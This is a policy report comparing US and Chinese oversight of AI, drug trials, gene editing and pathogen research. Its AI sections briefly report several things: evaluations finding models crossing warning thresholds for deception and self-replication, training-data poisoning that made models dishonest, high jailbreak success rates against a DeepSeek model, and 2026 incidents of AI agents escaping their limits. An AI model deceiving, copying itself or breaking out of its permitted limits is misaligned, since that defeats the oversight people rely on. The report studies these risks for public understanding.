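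The 2018 survey also asked how important it was, over the next ten years, "for tech companies and governments to carefully manage" various issues. The public rated "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" 2.52 out of 3 on average. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues put the question to AI researchers in 2019, and the average was only 1.77, the lowest for any of the 13 issues (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Only 17 per cent of the researchers they contacted took part, and some of those who did may have thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it.

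More recent polls show more worry about AI itself. In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In an NBC exit poll that November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, although many may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs. The Congress they elected takes office in January 2027, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have already formed a group to work on AI safety bills. They say they want to reduce the dangers without giving up American leadership.

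## How does China weigh AI safety against catching up?

Chinese companies, unlike American ones, usually need official clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. President Trump was therefore wrong to claim in November 2026 that Chinese AI developers faced no limits, though he was closer to the truth about the most serious dangers. China's binding rules deal mostly with political content and harm to consumers, while its officials address weapons and loss of control mainly through guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

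### What the binding rules cover

| Rules | Date | Main requirements | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Register influential algorithms; let users turn off personalised recommendations | Political content, consumer harm |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made images, voices and video) | In force January 2023 | Check users' identities; mark synthetic media | Political content, fraud |
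| Generative AI | In force August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for public services that could sway opinion | Political content; also discrimination, privacy and copyright |
| Labelling | In force September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden data marking AI-generated content | Rumours, fraud |
| Ethics review | Issued March 2026 | Ethics committees; expert review of some high-risk work | Effects on behaviour, emotions and health |
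| Human-like services | In force July 2026 | Limits on chatbots that form emotional bonds with users | Consumer harm, especially to children |

The generative AI rules restrain companies most, because they apply before launch. A company goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests its model against a national standard that lists 31 risks. The testers need at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers they sample must be acceptable.
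2. It puts a separate set of forbidden questions to the model, which has to refuse at least 95 per cent of them.
3. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there can run their own tests before the national office registers the service.

The first group of risks in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Other risks include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and breaches of privacy. None of the 31 specifically covers helping someone make a biological weapon, or a model escaping human control. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), by Human Rights in China, a group that campaigns against Chinese censorship, cites research that found political requirements are increasingly written into the technical standards for generative AI.

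Much of this takes companies time and money and protects the Communist Party rather than the public. But Chinese officials already test models before launch and could add questions about weapons or deception, while the US government has no such procedure to extend. The larger gap is that the rules apply to services for the public in China, so they don't stop a company from publishing a model's weights for anyone in the world to download.

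The 2026 rules on human-like AI services are easier to recognise as safety rules. The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued them jointly (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The rules ban content that encourages or glorifies suicide or self-harm (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). Services also may not push minors towards unsafe behaviour or extreme emotional reactions (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). They may not offer minors AI partners at all (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*), so companies lose young customers.

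The ethics rules of March 2026 come closest to addressing severe risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work. Certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review. A committee could use the review process to stop a dangerous project, but the high-risk category covers harm to individuals rather than catastrophes.

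### Guidance on severe risks

China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers dangers that worry many American researchers. According to *Foreign Affairs*' *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), these include the possibility that AI will make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, and that a system will copy itself until people can no longer control it. The second version also warns that open models make misuse easier to spread, even though such models dominate the Chinese industry, and it adds a principle about preventing loss of control.

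The framework recommends precautions to developers and users, but companies that ignore them face no penalty under it. TC260 had issued version 3.0 by 23 September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Two weeks earlier, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

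Chinese guidance sometimes develops into standards. The 31-risk standard began in 2024 as a technical document from the same committee. TC260 has since created a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI interprets in *AI Safety in China #26* as a sign that national standards may come faster. The newsletter also reports that several agencies warned about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. A standards report on agents then proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. It deals mainly with leaks and unauthorised actions, but also suggests limits on how independently an agent can act and ways for people to intervene.

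A general AI law looks further away. The State Council listed a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to add a short passage that supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring. In October 2026, Concordia AI was still reporting on drafts by legal experts, not a government bill.

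The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, it hosted the event's first plenary session on safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). The association can bring experts together, but it has no known power to order a test of an AI system or delay its release.

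Chinese AI safety research has grown quickly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of an American podcaster's visit, cites Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers, which rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. Some of that increase reflects the growth of AI research generally.

### What Chinese testers have found

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of 18 language models from Chinese and American developers. It covered seven areas of risk:

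- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory set two thresholds in each area. A model that crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the "red line", developers should suspend work on it or withdraw it. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, crossed it for deception or self-replication. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research.

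The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and thought only a more detailed study could settle the matter. *Foreign Affairs* describes the finding less cautiously, reporting that the laboratory "identified biological and chemical risks in most models". The result shows that Chinese researchers are looking for the same dangers as American ones, but it is weak evidence about how much a model would help a real attacker.

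A second round in 2026 used harder tests, including 17 complex hacking scenarios. The newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion than earlier ones. The testers also found that corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data could make the model dishonest about unrelated subjects. A company that trains on text from the open internet may never notice so small a share. Other experiments examined how agents' behaviour can deteriorate as they add to their own memory and tools.

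Concordia AI runs a separate project that monitors AI developers for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It began with 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek (*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). In its report for early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI helped to write the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework and promotes international cooperation, so it has an interest in showing that China takes safety seriously, but these results are unwelcome for Chinese developers as well as American ones.

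Official bodies are less worried than the researchers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Testing by such bodies is partly voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state-backed institute was inviting companies to register for its 2026 assessments.

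The Shanghai laboratory's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. But the laboratory is not a regulator and can't impose the framework on Alibaba or DeepSeek. The US position is similar in this respect, since Trump's June 2026 order calls for tests but doesn't require them.

### How do Chinese and American developers compare?

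The widest comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and has an interest in low marks for everyone. In its December 2025 index, expert reviewers graded eight companies:

| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US (laboratory based in Britain) | C |
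| xAI | US | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D |
| Meta | US | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba | China | D− |

The three Chinese companies scored badly on the index, but so did Meta and xAI, so being American evidently doesn't make a developer careful. The largest gap was between the top three companies and all the rest. The index depends heavily on what companies publish. A Chinese developer that reports privately to its regulator gets little credit, although outsiders can't judge the quality of what it reports.

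The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five American companies, including Meta and xAI, had since published or updated fuller safety frameworks. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The index also urged Anthropic to restore its promise to pause.

American government tests show a much wider gap. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models in 2025. When testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 gave harmful answers in 94 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions.

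The Commerce Department also restricts chip sales to China and promotes American AI abroad, so it had reason to publicise a bad result. But R1-0528 is an open-weight model, so anyone who doubts the figures can download it and repeat the tests. A better reason for caution is that R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so the figures don't describe what DeepSeek offers now. Jailbreak rates also measure how easily a model gives harmful help, not how useful that help is, so a more capable model that complies less often could be more dangerous.

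*Red Lines*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assessed seven Chinese developers. It concludes that their systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, and that each new model follows the Party's ideology more closely. The report takes its 12-times figure from the government, so it does not independently confirm it.

Chinese companies seem to be becoming more careful as their models improve. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. OpenAI and Anthropic took similar steps earlier. Pressure from officials may have prompted these measures as much as the companies' own judgement did, and none of the measures shows how well the safeguards work.

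### Is China's safety culture more dangerous?

Bill Drexel, who wrote CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), thinks that rules are a poor guide to China's behaviour. In his view China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI in the US-China contest. He and his co-authors have developed the argument since 2023, and it has four main parts:

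- **Haste.** The Party wants AI to advance quickly, and officials and companies know it.
- **Optimism.** About four in five Chinese people expect more good than harm from AI, compared with about 35 per cent of Americans, according to figures that Drexel's co-author Hannah Kelley cites in China-Russia Report's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*.
- **Crisis handling.** Officials in authoritarian states tend to hide bad news from their superiors, which lets a small failure grow. CNAS (2023) uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a warning.
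- **Censorship.** Engineers can't learn from accidents that nobody may discuss.

Drexel concludes that the United States may reduce the danger more by getting other countries to use American AI than by seeking limited safety agreements with Beijing.

The point about optimism is the weakest. Kelley says that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, and people can be hopeful about a technology because they trust someone to regulate it. The points about crises and censorship are stronger. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, killing 40 people, workers buried part of the wreckage within about a day, and censors told newspapers to limit their coverage. Yet the government also lowered train speeds, suspended approvals for new lines and punished officials. The network has since grown enormously with few fatal accidents. Chinese officials can evidently correct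 a dangerous rush, but in that case they did so only after a public disaster and an outcry they failed to suppress.

The lack of reported AI accidents in China is weak evidence against Drexel's argument. The best-known cases of AI agents escaping their limits in 2026 were American, including the attack on Hugging Face and a break-in at an Australian government portal that Hürriyet Daily News mentions. But American companies have more capable systems and disclosed many of these incidents themselves, while censorship might have hidden any similar incidents in China.

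Others argue the opposite, that Beijing restrains its companies more than Washington does. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying Bloomberg, describes strict domestic controls on AI, with oversight built into China's cybersecurity law. This view is right about harm to consumers, since Washington has no national equivalent of China's rules on AI companions. It is also right about political content, though few outside the Party would call controlling that content safety. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls parts of Beijing's concept of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

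Neither government requires companies to pass a safety test for catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model. American developers have slightly more binding duties, under California's SB 53. But China's regulators could probably stop a release within days if they became alarmed, without a new law. This makes China's safety depend unusually heavily on what a few senior officials believe.

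### Has Beijing relaxed rules for the sake of growth?

The clearest case is the set of rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration published a strict draft in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies and legal scholars complained that nobody could comply with parts of it, and the final version that July was much milder:

| April 2023 draft | July 2023 final version |
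|---|---|
| Generated content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Companies must retrain a model within three months to stop prohibited content recurring | No fixed deadline |
| Fines of up to 100,000 yuan written into the rules | Penalties left to existing laws |
| No general exemption for research | Exempts research and services not open to the public in China |

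The National Development and Reform Commission, whose main job is economic growth, also joined the agencies that issued the final text. Officials clearly gave weight to growth, partly to catch up with ChatGPT. But regulators might well have softened the text even without an American rival, because China's economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic that year and no language model could have met the original accuracy rule.

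The rules on human-like services may be another case. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor that writes about regulation, says the final version excludes customer service bots and productivity tools, which the December 2025 draft had covered. The change spares many businesses a cost, but it could equally be better drafting, since few people become emotionally dependent on a customer service bot.

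China's lack of an AI law is harder to interpret. The State Council dropped the law from its legislative plan in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had raised hopes for Chinese AI. The Carnegie Endowment finds that China has since put more emphasis on AI as an engine of growth, but that Chinese officials and experts also began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely in the same period. Beijing can still regulate AI through ministries, whose rules are faster to issue than a law and easier to reverse.

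Beijing also introduced labelling, ethics reviews and limits on AI companions after R1, when the contest with the United States was at its most intense, so rivalry has not made Chinese leaders reject every constraint. But they have avoided constraints that might slow their best developers. A government determined to catch up would probably do the same, but so would one that regards loss of control as a remote problem.

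### Why did Beijing reject a slowdown?

On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for its view. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive" development instead. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

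Amodei wanted AI development to slow and talks with Beijing, but he also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as asking China to stay behind permanently. That weekend, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a journal run by the internet regulator that some countries were using national security as a pretext to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to The Insider, a Russian news site relaying The Washington Post.

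Chen has also warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. He evidently sees no contradiction between controlling AI at home and refusing limits from abroad. Bloomberg's report likewise describes domestic regulation and international competition as separate matters for China's leaders.

Beijing lost nothing by refusing, because Trump was rejecting the same idea. It is therefore unclear what China would have done if Washington had offered to slow down too, without the export controls. Trump claimed on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would require.

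## Has competition changed how new medicines and gene technologies are approved?

In both the United States and China, a company normally needs a regulator's permission to test a new drug on people and to sell it. Neither country has dropped these requirements to compete. But China has made it much quicker to start a trial, and in 2026 American health officials cited Chinese speed as a reason to do the same. Most of the changes the American officials have made only reduce delays, but some of their proposals would also remove a check. China has meanwhile tightened its rules on editing genes that children inherit.

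### From the laboratory to the first patient

Before testing a drug on people, a developer studies it in cells and animals and works out how to manufacture it consistently. In the United States, the developer then sends its results and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an investigational new drug (IND) application. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and the hospitals that will run it must sign contracts. The first human trial, called Phase 1, is mainly meant to find a safe dose in a small group of people.

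| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | 380 days on average, from asking for an FDA advice meeting to applying | About 220 days, including the regulator's review |
| Regulator's review | 30 days | 60 working days, or 30 for priority drugs |
| Ethics review and contracts | Up to 13 months | On the 30-day route, developers promise to sign up a first patient within 12 weeks |

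The American times come from *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a reform plan by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA. The FDA's review is shorter than the Chinese regulator's, even on China's fast route, which takes 30 working days, or about six weeks. The long American delays come before and after the review. HHS partly blames the FDA, which has never clearly listed what a first trial requires. Companies therefore guess, and many spend months on studies the FDA doesn't need.

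Officials' comparisons with China are less precise than they sound. Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in April 2026 that getting to the regulator's go-ahead took about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China, according to *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a review by the law firm Cooley. But HHS counts the 380 days only up to the application. Mikhail, a senior FDA official, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that Phase 1 trials may take "up to two years" in the United States and nine months in China, which compares an American maximum with what seems to be a typical Chinese time.

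Companies do behave as if the gap is large. Steve Potts, who runs a small biotechnology company, said in KFF Health News' *As Politicians Argue About China, US Patients Find Cutting-Edge Treatment There* that nearly all of the 60 chief executives at a meeting in May planned to run their Phase 1 trials in Australia, Europe or China. He also said American companies now hide early results they once shared at conferences, because they fear faster Chinese competitors will use them.

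China overtook the United States in Phase 1 trials in 2021. In 2024 it registered more than 7,100 clinical trials of all kinds, 39 per cent of the world total, according to HHS. KFF Health News puts China's share of the new drugs in testing worldwide at up to 46 per cent in 2025. These measures of activity count a small study at one hospital the same as a study of thousands of patients, and they include many drugs that will fail.

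### How China became faster

Before 2015, companies in China often waited more than a year for permission to start a trial. When the regulator began to clear its backlog, its first big step was to make the rules stricter. In July 2015 it told the companies behind 1,622 pending drug applications to check their own trial data for fraud and errors, and they withdrew most of the applications. In 2017 China joined the international body that sets common technical standards for drug testing.

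Since 2019, developers in China have been able to start a clinical trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. The average review takes about 50 working days, according to CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025), an official explanation of the newer 30-day route. The newer route is only for certain drugs, including treatments for children and rare diseases, and drugs that companies are testing in several countries at once. The regulator says it applies the same technical standards on both routes. It also requires developers on the fast route to write a risk plan, and the doctor leading the trial must review the protocol before the company applies. If officials do as they say, the shorter review reduces delay without removing any checks, although reviewers with half the time may miss more.

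China's regulator started a pilot of 30-day reviews for innovative drug trials in July 2024 and had published a draft of the wider scheme by early July 2025, according to Covington's *China Proposes to Expand 30-Day Review Pathway for Innovative Drug Trials* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Considers Strict Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Approvals and Trade* presents the 30-day review as China's response to sanctions that Washington was considering in September 2025, but both steps came earlier. American pressure may still have added urgency, since an early version of the BIOSECURE Act was before Congress in 2024, but China had been shortening its reviews for years.

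Chinese hospitals can also start trials outside the ordinary drug-approval route. In an investigator-initiated trial, a doctor with funding tests a treatment after the hospital's own committees approve it. Researchers use this route especially for cell and gene therapies, and a company can use the early results to decide whether to pay for a full trial. HHS says comparable American trials might wait years to start. It also mentions "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control" in the Chinese trials but does not explain them. The route does remove a check, because no drug regulator examines the evidence before the first patient is treated.

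Some of China's speed in clinical trials has little to do with rules, so the FDA could not match it by copying Chinese procedures. Chinese hospitals have many patients who have not yet tried other treatments, which can make recruitment two to three times faster than at American sites, according to FDA figures in Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*.

### Which American changes remove a check?

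The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) said in 2025 that American companies face "slow, unpredictable, and complex regulations". It wanted Congress to tell regulators to create simple routes to market and exempt familiar products from unnecessary rules. An exemption removes a check, but that check may be unnecessary if nearly identical products have been safe for years.

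Members of both parties have introduced bills based on these proposals. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act of April 2025 would create a White House coordination office and simpler routes to market, according to the BioSpace opinion article *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*. The Foundation for Enabling Biotechnology Innovation Act and the National Biotechnology Safety Act, introduced that September, aim to bring products to market sooner and improve how officials assess the risks of new technology. In June 2026 NSCEB still listed all three as introduced, though Congress had put a related provision in a spending bill in November 2025.

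The bills cover biotechnology in general, and most changes to drug trials have come from the FDA and HHS. HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026, after the FDA had asked Congress for a faster optional route into Phase 1. It expects clearer requirements alone to save companies 6 to 12 months. The main changes and proposals differ in what they would remove:

| Change | Status in late 2026 | What it removes |
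|---|---|---|
| Clearer advice on the manufacturing data a first trial needs | Published | Delay |
| Review of each part of an application as it is ready | Pilot | Delay |
| One ethics review for a trial at several hospitals | FDA considering a rule | Mostly delay, though a second committee might catch a problem that the first missed |
| Fewer animal tests, such as one species instead of two | Draft guidance for some drugs | A check, where the FDA thinks it adds little |
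| One main trial plus supporting evidence to show that a drug works | Draft guidance | A check, the second main trial |
| Starting low-risk trials by notifying the FDA, as in Australia | Proposals in Congress | A check, the regulator's advance review |

The FDA's pilot to shorten drug approval times is the step that officials have most directly justified by the speed of trials abroad. When it announced the final design on 15 September, the FDA (2026) said that faster trials in China and Australia were "threatening America's leadership in scientific innovation". Under the pilot, a company works with an outside research institution, such as a university hospital, which checks the application and recommends improvements. The company sends the FDA each part when it is ready, and the formal 30-day review begins once the last part arrives. Mondaq's *FDA Opens Applications For New Pilot To Shorten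 Drug Approval Times* notes that the FDA's legal standards stay the same and that the agency can still stop any trial.

Mikhail suggests that the research institution in the pilot could also help run the trial or operate its sites. An institution that hopes to do so has a reason to play down problems in the application. The FDA's own full review limits this risk, but the risk would grow if busy reviewers started to rely on the institution's opinion. The FDA took applications until 30 October, so it was too soon for results in early December.

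Competition with China is a weaker explanation for the guidance on relying on one main trial. HHS included the guidance in Operation TrialBlazer, but argued that better biological knowledge and data now make a second trial unnecessary for many drugs. The FDA's 2019 draft already allowed exceptions for rare and life-threatening diseases. According to Cooley, the new draft makes the medical context decisive and lets the FDA accept trial designs that leave more doubt about whether a drug works. A single trial also usually includes fewer patients than two, so rare side effects are more likely to emerge only after approval.

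Other proposals would use lower fees or restrictions on Chinese data to bring trials back to the United States. According to BioSpace, the FDA has proposed halving its application fee, a saving of about $2.3 million, for drugs with a Phase 1 trial in the United States that starts after 1 October 2027. House appropriators have suggested a ban on using data from China to support an application to start a trial. Such a ban would exclude data regardless of their quality, and companies might have to repeat tests on animals or people.

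### Useful learning or lower standards?

The best argument for seeing the American reforms as useful learning comes from Australia, which has let many trials start by notification since 1991, long before Chinese biotechnology was a concern. An ethics committee reviews each trial, but the regulator does not examine the study data beforehand. The Republican senator Bill Cassidy and the Democratic representative Jake Auchincloss both want to test a version of this system. Since it comes from an American ally, faster trials don't have to be a product of rivalry.

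American companies were also testing drugs abroad well before China caught up. HHS reported in 2010 that more than half of trial sites were outside the United States and 80 per cent of applications to sell a drug contained foreign data. Cost and convenience would therefore have given officials a reason to act even without China's rise, which probably explains the urgency of the 2026 measures better than their content.

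Peter Kolchinsky, an American investor with holdings in Chinese biotechnology, rejects the idea that the United States and China are in a contest. "We are collaborating with them to cure cancer," he told KFF Health News. He has a financial interest in saying so, but American patients have benefited from Chinese drugs. KFF Health News describes a New York woman whose son bought sunvozertinib, a lung cancer drug, in Shanghai because she couldn't get it at home. China approved the drug in 2023 and the FDA approved it in July 2025. Faster FDA review alone would not have got the drug to her, because it was still not on sale in the United States in mid-October 2026, at least 15 months after the FDA approved it.

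Those who fear lower standards can cite a 2008 study of review deadlines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA economists disputed the data. The study looked at permission to sell drugs, not to test them, but China's reviews of proposed trials also have a deadline, and a trial may go ahead if the regulator has not responded by then.

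There is less evidence on early trials. The American case for reform relies on figures for speed, and would be more convincing if it included injury rates from early trials in China, Australia and the United States. Some harm will occur even under careful rules. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving a new antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys. Critics of animal testing cite the case because the monkey tests failed to reveal the danger, but it is also a reason for regulators to look closely at the first dose given to people.

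Some doubts about Chinese data concern whether the results apply elsewhere. In 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 for more trials of sintilimab, a lung cancer drug tested only in China. The patients did not reflect the American population, and the trial had not compared the drug with the best treatment Americans then received. The FDA turned the drug down, although the developers had offered to sell it cheaply.

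### How China tightened its rules on gene editing

In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Because he edited them as embryos, they may pass the changes on to their own children. He had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to keep a father from infecting his child. A court found that his team had forged ethics documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

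Prosecutors had to use that charge because China had no criminal law on gene editing. Until then it had relied mostly on administrative rules and ethical guidelines, according to Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*. China then added controls at several levels:

- **2020:** Legislators put provisions on human gene editing in the Civil Code.
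- **March 2021:** An amendment made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*. Offenders face up to seven years in prison.
- **2023:** New measures strengthened ethics reviews of research on people.
- **July 2024:** A national guideline called clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not permitted", as Wei (2024), in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*, reported.
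- **May 2026:** A regulation on new biomedical technologies took effect.

China's State Council Order 818 (2025) covers treatments that act on human cells or molecules and that doctors have not yet used in China. Only top-grade hospitals may test them, and they can't charge the participants. Two hospital committees must approve each study, and the hospital must report it to the national health authority within five working days. The authority doesn't have to approve the study in advance, but it must stop one that poses major risks. A hospital that tests a banned technology faces a fine of at least 1 million yuan ($140,000) and a five-year research ban, and the people responsible can lose the right to do such research for life.

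Order 818 also helps Chinese companies. Once the health authority approves a technology, hospitals can charge for it without ordinary drug registration, as Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026) explains. Sun Yat-sen University's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* praises this combination as "openness with boundaries and innovation with regulation", and highlights a 20-working-day limit on approvals. That limit excludes the time experts spend on assessment, for which Order 818 sets no deadline.

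Hospital trials of cell therapies had operated under weaker rules than drugs, and according to the Chinese lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues, rules on medical technologies had lagged behind those on drugs for six years. Order 818 is expected to eliminate a "gray market" in such trials, BioWorld (2026) reports. The order is therefore good evidence that Beijing will add constraints in a field where it wants to lead, at least when they come with a faster route to market.

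The ban on edited babies is weaker evidence of that kind. Chinese companies give up little by obeying it, since no country has an open market for heritable editing, and the scandal over He Jiankui's experiment had embarrassed Chinese science abroad. Since late 2015, the US Congress has also barred the FDA from considering trials that edit embryos to create a pregnancy, through a clause in its yearly spending laws. The NSCEB treats He's experiment as a sign that Chinese scientists want to use gene editing for "population improvement". But China's government imprisoned him and then made such experiments a crime, which is hard to reconcile with a state plan to improve the population this way.

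Enforcement is less certain. BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines* counts the 2024 guideline as at least the fourth national version of the same ban, and notes that the ethics committee behind it had already lost its administrative role. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, noted that the criminal ban treats gene editing as illegal medical practice, leaving unclear how it would apply to qualified doctors. Order 818 partly closes that gap by letting officials punish licensed hospitals and their staff. BioEdge describes long-standing enforcement problems, including little transparency and large differences between regions. It also reported that He Jiankui was back in a laboratory after prison, working on gene therapies and recruiting patients with a muscle-wasting disease.

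## How does the rivalry affect the control of dangerous biological research?

A virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread to any country, so Americans and Chinese people each have a direct interest in how carefully the other country's laboratories work. Both governments have tightened their rules on dangerous pathogens since 2020, largely without consulting each other. They have also closed several channels through which each could learn what was happening in the other's laboratories.

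### American rules on pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new property, often to learn how a disease might change in nature. The Obama administration paused funding for some of this work in 2014, after accidents at government laboratories. A broader oversight policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025).

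The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. The director of the National Institutes of Health called this the first explicit prohibition, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Research that might produce such an outcome, but isn't meant to, can still receive funding after a review:

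1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could produce a banned outcome.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work within the rules.
3. A single national review body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
4. The institution's committee checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed the line, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours.

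A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

Scientists disagree about whether the ban is clear enough to work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such research, welcomes the broad wording because no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese website Huxiu, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the same wording could make the policy too loose or too strict. It also reports that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the United States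 less prepared for outbreaks.

Under the policy, institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report risky research that somebody else pays for, while those that receive none are only encouraged to follow the rules. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

American officials had been moving towards tighter oversight for a decade, so they might well have restricted research at home even without the rivalry. The policy's foreign provisions are easier to connect to China. The policy bans funding for all life sciences research in a "country of concern", however harmless the research is. A joint study of how to prevent laboratory infections would therefore be ineligible if part of it took place in such a country. The policy doesn't name the countries, and officials had until 17 November 2026 to list the institutions and people it covers.

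### China's Biosecurity Law and laboratory rules

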